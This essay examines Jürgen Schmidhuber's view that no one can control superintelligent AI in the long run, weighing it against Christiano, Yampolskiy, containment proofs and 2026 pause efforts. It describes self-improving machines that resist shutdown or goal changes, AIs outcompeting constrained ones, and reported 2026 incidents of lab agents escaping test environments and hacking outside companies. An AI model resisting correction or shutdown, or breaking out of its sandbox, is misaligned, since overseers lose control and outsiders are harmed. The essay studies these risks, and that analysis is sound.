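# Jürgen Schmidhuber's view that no one can control superintelligent AIs in the long run

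## What does Schmidhuber say about control over AI, now and in the long run?

Jürgen Schmidhuber (born in Munich in 1963) is a German computer scientist and a pioneer of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind most of today's AI. He and his student Sepp Hochreiter developed long short-term memory (LSTM), a network that retains information across long sequences such as a spoken sentence, and published it in a journal in 1997. His lab's methods improved speech recognition on more than two billion Android phones, according to ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), the notice for his keynote at the machine-learning conference that April. He is scientific director of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA and also works at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he co-chairs a centre for generative AI. People have called him the father of modern AI, according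 to his author page at Scientific American, *Stories by Jürgen Schmidhuber*, and that reputation is much of why audiences ask him about the technology's future. He has also spent years disputing who deserves the credit for deep learning.

Schmidhuber's work on self-improving programs bears on the question of control. In ordinary machine learning, people write a learning rule that adjusts the program but stays fixed itself. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) describes his attempts to remove that restriction. His 1987 diploma thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds programs by variation and selection, to itself, so that it also bred better methods of breeding. In 1994 came a learning program that could change the way it changed itself, with a check that kept only changes that went on raising its reward per unit of time. The Gödel machine of 2003 is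 a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite serves its utility function, the formal statement of what it tries to maximise. He wants self-improvement with no limits "other than the limits of computability and physics". According to the conference notice, his main goal since the age of 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. So when he predicts that AI will outgrow people, he is describing the success of his own programme, and one would not expect him to present it as an accident.

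### What losing control would mean

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a somewhat stricter definition, under which the AI must surpass humans "in all capacities", including economic and military ones. Control is the lasting ability of humans to correct, redirect or shut down an AI, whatever its aims. Alignment is a different remedy, which makes the AI's own aims match what people want so that it behaves well even where no one can force it to.

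Under these definitions, the claim that humans will lose control of AI is separate from the claim that AI will harm them. An aligned superintelligence could be entirely beyond human control and do no damage, and a drone under perfect control can kill people if someone orders it to.

The MIRI authors, who expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, also distinguish losing control of AI from catastrophe. They hold that AI will not stop at the human level and that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals. To conclude that building it would be lethal, they need a further premise, that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Without that premise, their argument leaves a powerful machine that no one can stop, which is alarming but not yet a catastrophe.

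Other people accept the loss of control but forecast something quite different. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI*, a July 2026 interview, Musk expects AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and humans to lose control in ten, yet he also predicts an "age of amazing abundance". Both forecasts are open to doubt, but they are compatible. The claim about control also has a mathematical version. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* reports that an international team, including Manuel Cebrian, concluded from theoretical calculations that controlling a superintelligent AI would be fundamentally impossible. Such a result does not show what the uncontrolled machine would do.

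Schmidhuber belongs with those who expect control to go and do not expect disaster to follow.

### Tools first, then AIs with goals of their own

Schmidhuber's fullest recent account is *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024), a talk with audience questions that the Spanish bank BBVA (2024) released on 21 November. In it he divides the future into two periods. In the near term, he says, AI remains centred on humans. People use it to read scans, translate for taxi drivers and search for catalysts that pull carbon dioxide out of the air. He says 95 per cent of AI research aims to make human lives easier.

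People are in charge during this period, though Schmidhuber expects them to hand over much of their control. In medicine, he says, programs now make suggestions and a doctor decides, while regulators keep the programs from taking over before they have been tested. Later, in many cases, there will be no human in the loop. He compares this to the airbag, which deploys without a human decision and occasionally causes a driver to drown after the car has slid into a river. Societies still made airbags compulsory because on average they save lives. This is a loss of control only in a weak sense, because regulators can change the rule again and airbags won't resist.

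He also uses the word "control" when discussing who will own AI. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*, which was circulating on a web forum by May 2025, he estimates that a data centre worth $500 billion today will be worth $50 billion in five years and $5 billion in ten, so that AI "will not be controlled by a few big AI utilities" and everyone will own a cheap AI. This forecast is about which humans control AI, so it is consistent with his long-run view. Wide ownership may even make the long-run problem harder, since a billion owners are more difficult to coordinate than five companies. When a questioner at the BBVA event asked how "we" could prevent malicious uses of AI, he answered that we cannot, because there is no "us", only eight billion people with different opinions about what is good for them.

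Schmidhuber's argument about the long run starts with AIs that set their own goals. He contrasts them with systems that "slavishly imitate" what humans have taught them, and says his lab has had simple examples of AIs that set their own goals for decades. He compares them to babies, who learn little from their parents' instruction and a great deal from experiments they invent themselves. The technical version dates from 1990 and uses two neural networks. One produces actions, and the other predicts their results. The second learns to reduce its prediction errors, while the first learns to choose actions whose results the second still predicts wrongly. The system therefore keeps exploring what it cannot yet predict, and no programmer has to list the experiments in advance. Schmidhuber also claims that AIs without the freedom to set their own goals will not become as smart as AIs that have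 it.

He then predicts that self-driven AIs will solve many problems of interest to people, head for outer space, where most of the resources are, and develop in a way that humans cannot keep up with. Near the end of the session he imagines an AI civilisation looking back on its origins and remembering that "at some point the tools weren't tools any longer". The same change from tool to independent agent appears in the programme for Tim Scarfe's interview *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), released on 16 January 2025 from footage shot earlier. His lecture in Turin on 30 March 2026, *Past, Present, Future, and far Future of Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes the future from the far future in its title.

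### How close he comes to saying that no one can control them

"No one can control them in the long run" is a paraphrase of Schmidhuber's position. His own closest wording comes from his keynote at the AI for Good Global Summit in June 2017. He said that the AI civilisation will choose its own goals and spread "in a way where humans cannot follow", and that people will not remain the crown of creation. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reproduces an account of the speech written by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

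The paraphrase is fair, but it depends on both halves of the sentence. The part about following is weaker than the paraphrase on its own, because engineers can steer a space probe by radio past Saturn, where nobody can follow it. The other half, about the AIs choosing the goals, removes control, because no one can correct them if they do so far away and faster than people can understand.

At the BBVA event, the most direct question Schmidhuber got about control that day came from a man named David, who asked whether people who feared a self-aware AI slipping out of control had something to be afraid of. Schmidhuber said in a single sentence that he did not have "exactly a reassuring message" and that he saw little reason to worry. He spent the rest of a long answer on self-awareness and did not return to control. He explained that a network that models the world in order to plan will end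 up modelling itself, and that by this account simple conscious machines have existed since 1991.

In an October 2026 post on X about controlling very smart AIs, he repeated an idea from a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG: future superintelligent AIs will be "mostly interested in other superintelligent AIs" and about as concerned with humans as humans are with ants. The AI researcher Jakob Foerster reported on a talk Schmidhuber gave in Oxford in November 2026. That report is second-hand, so Schmidhuber's wordings from 2017 and 2024 are better evidence of his views.

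### What he leaves vague

Schmidhuber gives timescales for his other predictions about AI, but not for when people will lose the power to switch the machines off, so no one can check that prediction. In the 2017 keynote he expected AI comparable to human intelligence within a few decades and superhuman AI very soon after, though he granted that "no one can say exactly when". In November 2024, when a questioner asked about AI surpassing people, he said, at least half jokingly, that an AI superhuman at basically everything could "still take months, if not years". He expects AI to start spreading into space this century, and to take a few hundred thousand years to cover the galaxy and tens of billions of years to cover the rest. These forecasts assume that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, and so a million times cheaper in thirty.

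Schmidhuber's remarks about hardware suggest when the long run might begin. In his September 2026 note on self-improvement, he writes that self-improving software has become practical, but that full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world. Two years earlier, he had told a twelve-year-old in the BBVA audience that no AI-driven robot could do what a boy of that age does with a football, and that none could come to the house and fix the wiring. As long as this holds, AIs depend on people for chips, power and repairs, which gives people a means of controlling them. The long run would then start when machines can build and maintain machines without help. This is an inference, since Schmidhuber does not define the long run that way himself, and people could well lose control earlier if they came to rely on software they no longer dared to turn off.

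It is also unclear whether "control" covers influence over what an AI wants at the start. When Schmidhuber explains how his agents work, a human writes the objective, which is to collect as much pleasure signal and as little pain signal as possible until the end of the agent's life. A robot with a low battery then learns for itself to drive to the charging station and steer around the furniture. The robot sets its own goals in the sense that nobody programmed them, but they serve an objective that a person wrote. If the AIs of the long run set their own goals only in this sense, their designers keep a great deal of influence, all of it exercised before the machine starts up, which alignment researchers would say is when it matters. The Gödel machine supports this reading, because each rewrite has to serve the utility function already in place. But if he means that the AIs will replace the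 objective itself, the designers' early influence may disappear.

The 2011 exchange *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* suggests how he might reconcile the two. There he doubts only that anyone can make sure all AIs are provably friendly, meaning mathematically proven to act in accordance with human values. On this reading, a builder may be able to choose the aims of one machine even though nobody can choose them for every machine. He has not put it in those terms, but the distinction matters because it determines whether careful designers can still do some good.

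### His statements from 2011 to 2026

Over these fifteen years, Schmidhuber has consistently held that AI will surpass human intelligence and that people will not be able to make all AIs pursue the goals people choose. His calm about this and his deadpan way of expressing it have changed little. His timetable has changed the most, from decades to possibly much less, and by 2026 he puts more emphasis on the physical machinery that is still missing.

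- **2011**, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*: attempts to allow only provably friendly AIs "seem doomed"; the risk of AI wiping out humanity is low "for the next few months".
- **June 2017**, AI for Good keynote, in TelecomTV: AI reaches the human level within a few decades, then sets its own goals and expands beyond human reach.
- **2017**, interview with BCG: superintelligent AIs will take an interest mainly in one another.
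- **December 2017**, The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017): machines smarter than humans arrive within two decades, and they will not really rule people.
- **November 2024**, BBVA talk by Schmidhuber: AI serves people in the near term and outgrows them later; no "exactly reassuring" message, and little reason to worry.
- **January 2025**, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*: AIs pass from tools to agents with their own goals; he dismisses fears of a conflict with humans.
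- **By May 2025**, *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber*: cheap AI for everyone, with no small group of companies in control.
- **September 2026**, technical note by Schmidhuber: self-improving software is practical now; full self-improvement still waits for hardware that can improve itself.
- **October 2026**, post on X about controlling very smart AIs: the expectation of 2017 again, that such AIs will care mostly about each other.
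- **November 2026**, talk in Oxford: known through Jakob Foerster's report.

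## Why does he think human control cannot last?

Schmidhuber expects people to lose control because many AIs will compete with one another. Even if some builders make obedient machines, he expects other AIs to exist alongside them, and he thinks the AIs that are best at multiplying will become dominant.

His clearest statement of this dates from June 2011, when a user of LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, emailed researchers questions about AI risk. One question was whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they try to build general AI. Schmidhuber answered by quoting one of his own papers without naming it. The paper is probably *Philosophers & futurists, catch up* (2012), his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, in which he complains that many futurists and philosophers are unaware of how far progress towards self-improving AI has already come.

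### The argument of 2011

The passage in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* is only a few sentences long. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Self-improving AI becomes practical.
2. Somebody posts the recipe, as code "into which one can plug arbitrary utility functions".
3. Many users give their AIs many different goals, and these often conflict at least partly with human goals.
4. The laws of physics and the supply of resources determine which utility functions help their AIs to multiply and dominate.
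5. The survivors define in hindsight which values are "good", because only survivors promote their values.

If some AIs are unfriendly, it does not follow that nobody can control any of them, or that the unfriendly ones will matter much. Schmidhuber's conclusion also requires uncontrolled AIs to outgrow controlled ones, but he does not argue that they will. He leaves the outcome to physics and resources, which might just as well favour AIs that people trust with money, land and electricity, at least while people own those things.

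He also argues against something easy to refute, a guarantee that every AI in the world is provably friendly. People could fall far short of that very high standard while well-behaved machines still held nearly all the power.

The remark about survivors is a prediction about whose values will have defenders later, and it is no reason to think those values would be better than the ones that lost.

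### What the Gödel machine adds

The recipe Schmidhuber had in mind was the Gödel machine, or something like it. As Schmidhuber (2003) explains in *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with a program for acting in the world and a second program that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever its designers know about its environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The searcher looks for a possible rewrite of the code together with a proof of this statement:

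utility of making the rewrite now > utility of keeping the present code and searching on

The machine rewrites itself only then. The right-hand side already counts any better rewrite the machine might find later, so the machine does not automatically accept the first small gain.

The same test protects the machine's goal. A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. A machine told to cure as many diseases as possible would switch to collecting stamps only if it could prove that the switch would cure more diseases. In this design, the danger comes from the number of makers and the variety of things they want, rather than from a machine drifting away from what its maker wanted.

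But a machine can keep its maker's goal without staying under its maker's control. If the designer later tries to install a new goal, the machine will judge that change by the old goal too, and will usually count it as a loss. Switching the machine off raises the same problem. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot earns reward in proportion to how long it lives, so it tries to live as long as possible. Unless the utility function gives weight to accepting shutdown, such a machine has a reason to avoid it. He also sees no reason why a Gödel machine should not add to its own hardware. One with a hundred years to live might spend ten of them building faster computers from the physical resources around it. Alignment researchers call survival and acquiring resources instrumental goals, because they help an agent achieve almost any final goal. AIs with quite different utility functions could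 therefore end up competing for the same matter and energy.

No one has built a practical Gödel machine. In 2011 Schmidhuber mentioned the "ominous constant slowdown" that makes such universal methods too slow for many real problems, and a LessWrong commenter pointed out that a brute-force search for the best program under a megabyte involves numbers like 2 to the power of a million. Today's large language models also have no place to insert a utility function. Developers shape their behaviour by training, and cannot be sure what aims the training has produced. Building an AI with a chosen goal is therefore less straightforward than he imagined, but his argument requires only that many people can get capable AIs to pursue different things.

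### How a small advantage adds up

A worked example shows what the competition step requires. The numbers are an illustration and are not Schmidhuber's. Suppose that AIs under no constraint start with 1 per cent of all resources, and that people and the AIs they control have the other 99 per cent. If the unconstrained AIs grow by 10 per cent a year and everyone else by 8 per cent, the ratio between them rises by a factor of 1.10/1.08 each year. They reach half of the total when that ratio has grown 99-fold:

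t = ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.08) ≈ 250 years

If the growth rates were 50 and 20 per cent, the same formula would give about 21 years. The starting share matters little. If the unconstrained AIs began with 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the wait would only double, to about 500 years in the slow case and 41 in the fast one. If both sides grew equally fast, the share would stay at 1 per cent for ever.

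So the argument depends almost entirely on whether unconstrained AIs keep growing faster than constrained ones, and on whether the majority tolerates this. An AI that has to wait for a person to approve its plans, or that refuses to take other people's property, may well grow more slowly than one without these constraints. It is harder to believe that the majority would tolerate the gap, because in the slow case the unconstrained AIs would still hold only about 6 per cent after a century, which gives everyone else a long time to respond.

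### Withholding the recipe, stopping rivals, copying them

One early commenter on the 2011 exchange, jimrandomh, agreed that attempts to allow only friendly AIs would fail once the recipe was out, but was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn the obvious conclusion that whoever finds the recipe should not publish it. Secrecy would gain time, but it would work permanently only if everyone who found the recipe later also kept quiet, and it would leave the first discoverer with a great deal of power.

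Another commenter, loup-vaillant, thought Schmidhuber was contradicting himself. In the same exchange, Schmidhuber had rated the chance that an AI could improve itself from human level or below to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days as "high for the next few decades". If that happened, the first such AI might take over before any rival existed. It would then be a singleton, a single agent or coalition powerful enough to prevent rivals from arising, and there would be no contest whose outcome physics could determine. David Krueger replied some years later that much depends on how quick the jump is, since the world is large and an AI without physical means could run into many practical problems. The objection does weaken the competition argument, but a singleton would preserve human control only if people controlled it.

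The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more developed reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He too starts with unaligned AI holding 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans holding 99. The assumption is that for any strategy the unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent one. If the AI earns money by running a company, an aligned AI can run the same kind of company and put the money in its owners' account. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. In the example above, the assumption means that the two growth rates are equal.

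Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways in which it could fail. The most important is alignment. If people can build very capable AIs but cannot align them with what people want, then they cannot copy the strategy of building a very capable AI. Humans are also fragile, so an AI with no use for them could threaten to release a plague. And humans like to use their resources for things other than gaining future influence. If an AI puts all its resources into future influence and people put in a tenth of theirs, the AI's share might end up nearer 10 per cent than 1. Still, he considers the assumption a good enough approximation to work with, and adds that a majority can stop a minority instead of copying it.

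Wei Dai raised the objection that bears most directly on control in the comments. He argued that an AI that defers to its user will also respect the user's mistakes, and so will do worse than a rival that pursues its own goals without interference. Christiano replied that the user could give a broader instruction than "start a car company", such as to acquire influence and make sure the user stays in control of it. That helps, but it leaves almost every decision about how to do so to the AI. If Christiano is right, people could keep most of the influence over the future while directing very little of it themselves, and they would depend on alignment to make that safe.

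Schmidhuber has applied a version of the same idea to the near term. In 2023, according to Fox News, he told The Guardian that the tools that improve people's lives can be used by bad actors, "but they can also be used against ...". He has not explained why this defence would stop working later.

### Could governments stop the race?

A majority can stop a minority only if it acts together, and Schmidhuber does not believe it will. "You cannot stop it," he said in the same interview, because countries have different goals and some will not take part in a moratorium. He gave his reasons at more length in *Governments and companies won't stop the AI race*, an article about the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Besides his usual point that humanity has no shared "we", he argued that Great Power A will always say that if it holds back, Great Power B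 will go ahead, perhaps in secret. He applied the same reasoning to Switzerland, which he thinks should stay at the forefront of research because a moratorium would only hurt its competitiveness.

Some people who are far more worried about AI than Schmidhuber agree with him on this point. MIT Sloan reported that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, told an audience that stopping AI development might be rational but that this was naive and unlikely. Hinton blamed competition between companies and between countries.

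Schmidhuber argues that states want different things and that each fears a rival will cheat in secret. The first claim is true but proves little, because the United States and the Soviet Union wanted very different things and still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons. Each side only had to prefer a limit to an unlimited race. The fear of cheating is a much better argument. Until states can check on each other, it gives each of them a reason to go ahead even if all of them would rather stop.

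In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They concede much of Schmidhuber's case. According to the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. A week before the statement, OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*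 (2026).

In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he followed this with proposals for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back, so the chance of disaster is not fixed. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Anthropic also acted alone, putting off training its next model by at least six weeks and promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The United Nations has called for a global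 framework as well.

Schmidhuber predicted in 2023 that many researchers, companies and governments would completely ignore the call for a pause. That no longer holds for company leaders, but it has held up better for governments. In September, policymakers around the world were still struggling to agree on what to do, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. A six-week delay by one company is also far short of a treaty.

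Most of these efforts would slow AI down without stopping it, so even complete success would not undermine his long-run claim unless people used the extra time to solve alignment or build some means of enforcement. A 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute went further. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people endorsed the letter's call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". Such a ban has no end date, and great powers would have to keep to it despite the suspicion of each other that Schmidhuber describes.

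### Attempts to prove that control is impossible

Other people have reached his conclusion without appealing to competition. The mathematical result mentioned earlier, from *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

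A perfect harm-checker would correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. It could then be used to find out whether any program T stops. Someone could write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so checking it for harm would solve the halting problem. Turing showed that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a universal computer can, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case.

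The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. Many programs are easy to predict, and engineers can choose to build one of those. A guard can also block anything it fails to prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such a guard by definition, because theirs must stop every harmful run and let every harmless one through. Without the second requirement, containment is possible, but the guard will also block some useful behaviour.

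They reasonably answer that this would make a superintelligence much less useful. Formal verification works for restricted programs such as train scheduling, but people will want a superintelligence to take in the state of the whole world and help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. They say its overseers could at best make the error rate very small, but never zero. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and does not follow from Turing's theorem.

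Schmidhuber's own account of the Gödel machine makes it hard for him to use this argument. In it, he discussed Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. He called the theorem's infinite domains irrelevant to a typical Gödel machine, which encounters a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. His machine also behaves like the cautious guard, since it makes only rewrites that it can prove useful.

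The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly that people cannot fully explain, predict or verify what a much more intelligent system will do, and so cannot be sure of controlling it. Alfonseca and colleagues quote his 2012 advice that an AI should never be let out of its confinement "regardless of circumstances". He holds that any solution can only be probabilistic. In Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, he reckons that safety research might raise the chance of aligned and controllable AI from 1 per cent to maybe 2.

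Small risks add up over a long enough period. If the chance of losing control were 1 per cent in every decade, the chance of keeping it for a thousand years would be about 37 per cent. But that figure depends on the risk staying constant. If the risk began at 1 per cent and halved every decade, the total over all future time would be under 2 per cent. Yampolskiy's pessimism therefore depends on safety not improving fast enough, and whether it will is an open question. Unlike Schmidhuber's argument, Yampolskiy's applies even if there is only one superintelligence and its makers are careful.

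### Those who think people can stay in control

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can give AIs objectives and guardrails that keep them subordinate to people. The Gödel machine's protection of its original goal gives this some support. But LeCun's argument is about what a careful engineer can do, so it does not address Schmidhuber's worry in 2011 about engineers who are not careful.

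Altman's answer is to limit the machines. Early in November 2026, he wrote on X that humans must never cede control to superintelligence. O'Shei (2026), in *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, called this incoherent because it assumes that people can build a superintelligence and still control it, and because AI already shapes which workers get rewarded. At the end of the month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and the company, made his position more specific by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow.

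Altman's proposal is more coherent than O'Shei allows. He is proposing to keep the gap between people and machines small enough for control to remain possible, not promising to control a machine however intelligent it becomes. But a limit on one company's models doesn't restrict anyone else's. In the same statement, OpenAI praises commercial competition for driving progress and notes that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. These pressures led Schmidhuber to say that no moratorium would hold.

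## Is today's AI built to serve people, as he says?

Schmidhuber's favourite evidence that today's AI serves people is his claim, made to The Guardian in May 2023, that 95 per cent of AI research serves "our old motto" of making people's lives longer, healthier and easier. According to Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?*, which reported the interview, he gave this as a reason not to try to halt progress on powerful AI, which he also thinks can't be halted.

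### Where the 95 per cent comes from

He was already using the figure in 2018. Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence* quotes him telling CNBC that "about 95 percent of all AI research" was about helping people live longer, healthier and happier lives. In his BBVA talk of November 2024, Schmidhuber gave 95 per cent again and assigned the other 5 per cent to weapons. ChatGPT appeared and the field changed enormously between the first and last of these statements, so a measured share would probably have moved at least a little. He did not cite a survey on any of the three occasions, or say whether he was counting papers, researchers or money. The figure is best read as an emphatic way of saying "nearly all".

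The 2024 version also suggests why his figure is so high. Weapons and service to people add up to 100 per cent, so everything that is not a weapon counts as service. That would include software that helps an employer watch its staff as well as software that finds tumours.

Some of his examples are good. In 2012 his team, which knew nothing about histology, won a contest to find dangerous cells in images of breast tissue. He invites audiences to search for papers that combine LSTM with diabetes, or with any of the United Nations' 17 development goals, and says they will find plenty, on crops, air quality and much else. They no doubt will, but a search for useful applications cannot show what share of the field those applications make up.

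Abeba Birhane and colleagues read 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and recorded the values each expressed. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), 71 per cent of the papers mentioned no societal need or impact. Another 16 per cent claimed a link to a societal need without justifying it, 9 per cent justified it somewhat, and 3 per cent did so rigorously. The most common value was performance, in 87 per cent of papers, and none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats this as a red flag and suggests that AI researchers may be predisposed to produce evidence that highlights benefits over harms.

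That infers a lot from what the papers leave out. A paper about training networks faster may never mention patients and still help a hospital. Even so, the result doesn't support Schmidhuber. Most of these papers were about improving methods for whatever purpose someone might later have. Counting them as efforts to make life easier credits the researchers with choices that other people made afterwards.

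The sample is also small and getting old. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, 2025) analysed more than 100,000 AI papers from 2014 to 2024 and found that teams of only computer scientists produce a growing share of the work on societal concerns such as healthcare, fairness, safety and misinformation. This supports Schmidhuber's view a little, since technical researchers seem to care more about effects on people than they did. But it is a share of the societal work, not of all AI research, and a paper on misinformation may well be about harm that AI does.

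### Customers, cheap computing and bad actors

The only argument he gave at BBVA for the 95 per cent figure was commercial. Companies want to sell things and people buy only what they think is good for them, so competition pushes companies towards AI that is good for people. He calls this a "tremendous bias" towards good AI.

This is partly true, because customers would abandon an assistant that kept deleting their files. But competition corrects only the faults that buyers notice and care about, and the buyer is often not the person affected, as when an employer buys monitoring software or an army buys a drone. Schmidhuber made a related point in an interview with the Chinese outlet Jazzyear (田, 2024, *Jürgen Schmidhuber*). He said that corporations must maximise shareholder value while science seeks discoveries, and that nobody should expect such different objectives to be aligned. There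 seems to be little reason to expect shareholder value to align any more reliably with the good of humanity.

He also expects falling prices to make AI available to everyone. He repeated this in July 2026 in *AI Pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), an episode of Alex Kantrowitz's Big Technology Podcast. He argued that computing is getting cheaper so quickly that a trillion dollars' worth of AI chips bought today will lose $900 billion of its value in five years. He also said that companies can't protect their lead, because open-source developers match each record within a few months. In his view, the "little guy" only has to wait ten years to buy the same thing for 1 per cent of the price, and will run it at home without an internet connection. As a comparison, he recalled a rich acquaintance who had a telephone in his Porsche in the 1980s, and said that people in developing countries now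 carry far better ones. Kantrowitz objected that the big companies seem to be capturing most of the value, which Schmidhuber attributed to a bubble.

The $900 billion is a fall in the price of replacing the chips, which becomes a loss only if the chips don't earn back their cost in the meantime. He thinks they won't, because nobody has a business model that could do it. A bigger difficulty for the question of who benefits is that falling prices improve everyone's AI without closing the gap between rich and poor users. If a company and a household each keep spending the same amount, both will get a hundred times as much computing for it in ten years, and the ratio between them won't change. So the price trend supports his claim that ordinary people will own useful AI, but whether theirs will compare with the best depends on open-source developers keeping up.

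Making AI cheap for everyone also makes it cheap for people who want to do harm. His answer is that others can use the same tools against them. The war in Ukraine, an example he raised himself at BBVA, doesn't fit this answer well. Both armies use AI to detect camouflaged tanks, and this has not kept people on either side safe. The argument is stronger in computer security, where a defender who uses AI to find a flaw can fix it for every user of the program. How well defence works will vary by field, and he has not given a general reason to expect it to win.

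He keeps such dangers in proportion by comparing them with nuclear weapons. In June 2023 he told the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk that these weapons, a "60 year old technology" able to destroy civilisation in two hours, worried him far more than AI did. A year later he told Jazzyear that AI could be used as a weapon but did not currently pose new existential threats. This is a reasonable ranking of the dangers of 2023 and 2024. It does not extend to later systems, and he was careful not to claim that it does, telling The Guardian he was talking about "the new little dangers of AI that we see now".

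### Intention, training and behaviour

The claim that AI is built to serve people can mean that its developers intend it to be useful, that they train it to be useful, or that it is useful in practice. Schmidhuber's commercial argument is about intention, because it explains what companies want to make. Whether they succeed depends on what training teaches the system, which may not be what they intended.

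In one of his own examples, the developers of some early programs for detecting skin cancer wanted to help patients, but they trained the programs only on pictures of fair skin, and the programs failed completely on dark skin. Schmidhuber thinks this kind of bias is easy to correct in principle, by collecting more data from the people left out. He is right in this case, because doctors could see the fault and its cause was obvious, but a system is harder to correct when nobody knows what it has learned.

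Another example, from the July 2026 podcast, comes closer to that problem. Engineers give a learning robot pain sensors so that it will avoid damaging itself. If a man sometimes comes in and hits it on the head, the robot learns to recognise him, predict the pain and hide behind a curtain, though nobody programmed it to hide. So an engineer can choose the reward and pain signals without choosing the behaviour that results.

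Schmidhuber comes closest to a claim about training when he compares it to bringing up children. Jazzyear asked him how to make general AI safe if there is no room for trial and error. He replied that this was like refusing to have children because one of them might become a serial killer, and that educating babies and AIs in a friendly, rational and responsible way greatly improves the odds. It probably does, but parents start with a child whose nature is much like their own, and a badly trained AI, unlike a child, can be copied onto thousands of computers. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, is less confident that developers know how to educate AIs. In a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that today's AIs have goals "that we did not put in".

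### What AI agents did in 2026

The AI companies provide the clearest evidence that good intentions don't guarantee good behaviour. The OpenAI agents whose escape preceded the lab employees' statement in July broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. By December, according to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies make money from products that people find useful, and neither wanted this to happen. Customer choice offered little protection, because much of the harm fell on outsiders.

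Bengio told the news agency AFP in September that humanity is "losing control" of AI (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He describes agents acting on their own as the central threat and warns that they could breach any company's defences. Schmidhuber mentions nuclear weapons to show that AI is the smaller worry, while Bengio mentions them as a model for handling AI through treaties and international institutions. Bengio called the destruction of humanity an extreme possibility and said a shutdown of the banking system would be serious enough. He has a stake in the matter, since Canada and Germany awarded CAN$300 million to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to develop safer AI, the day after he spoke to AFP.

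The July break-in shows that agents can now do serious things that their developers neither asked for nor wanted, so developers' intentions do not guarantee how their agents will behave. The break-in alone does not show that people are permanently losing control. OpenAI lost control of some agents for a time, but it could still change its models or withdraw them.

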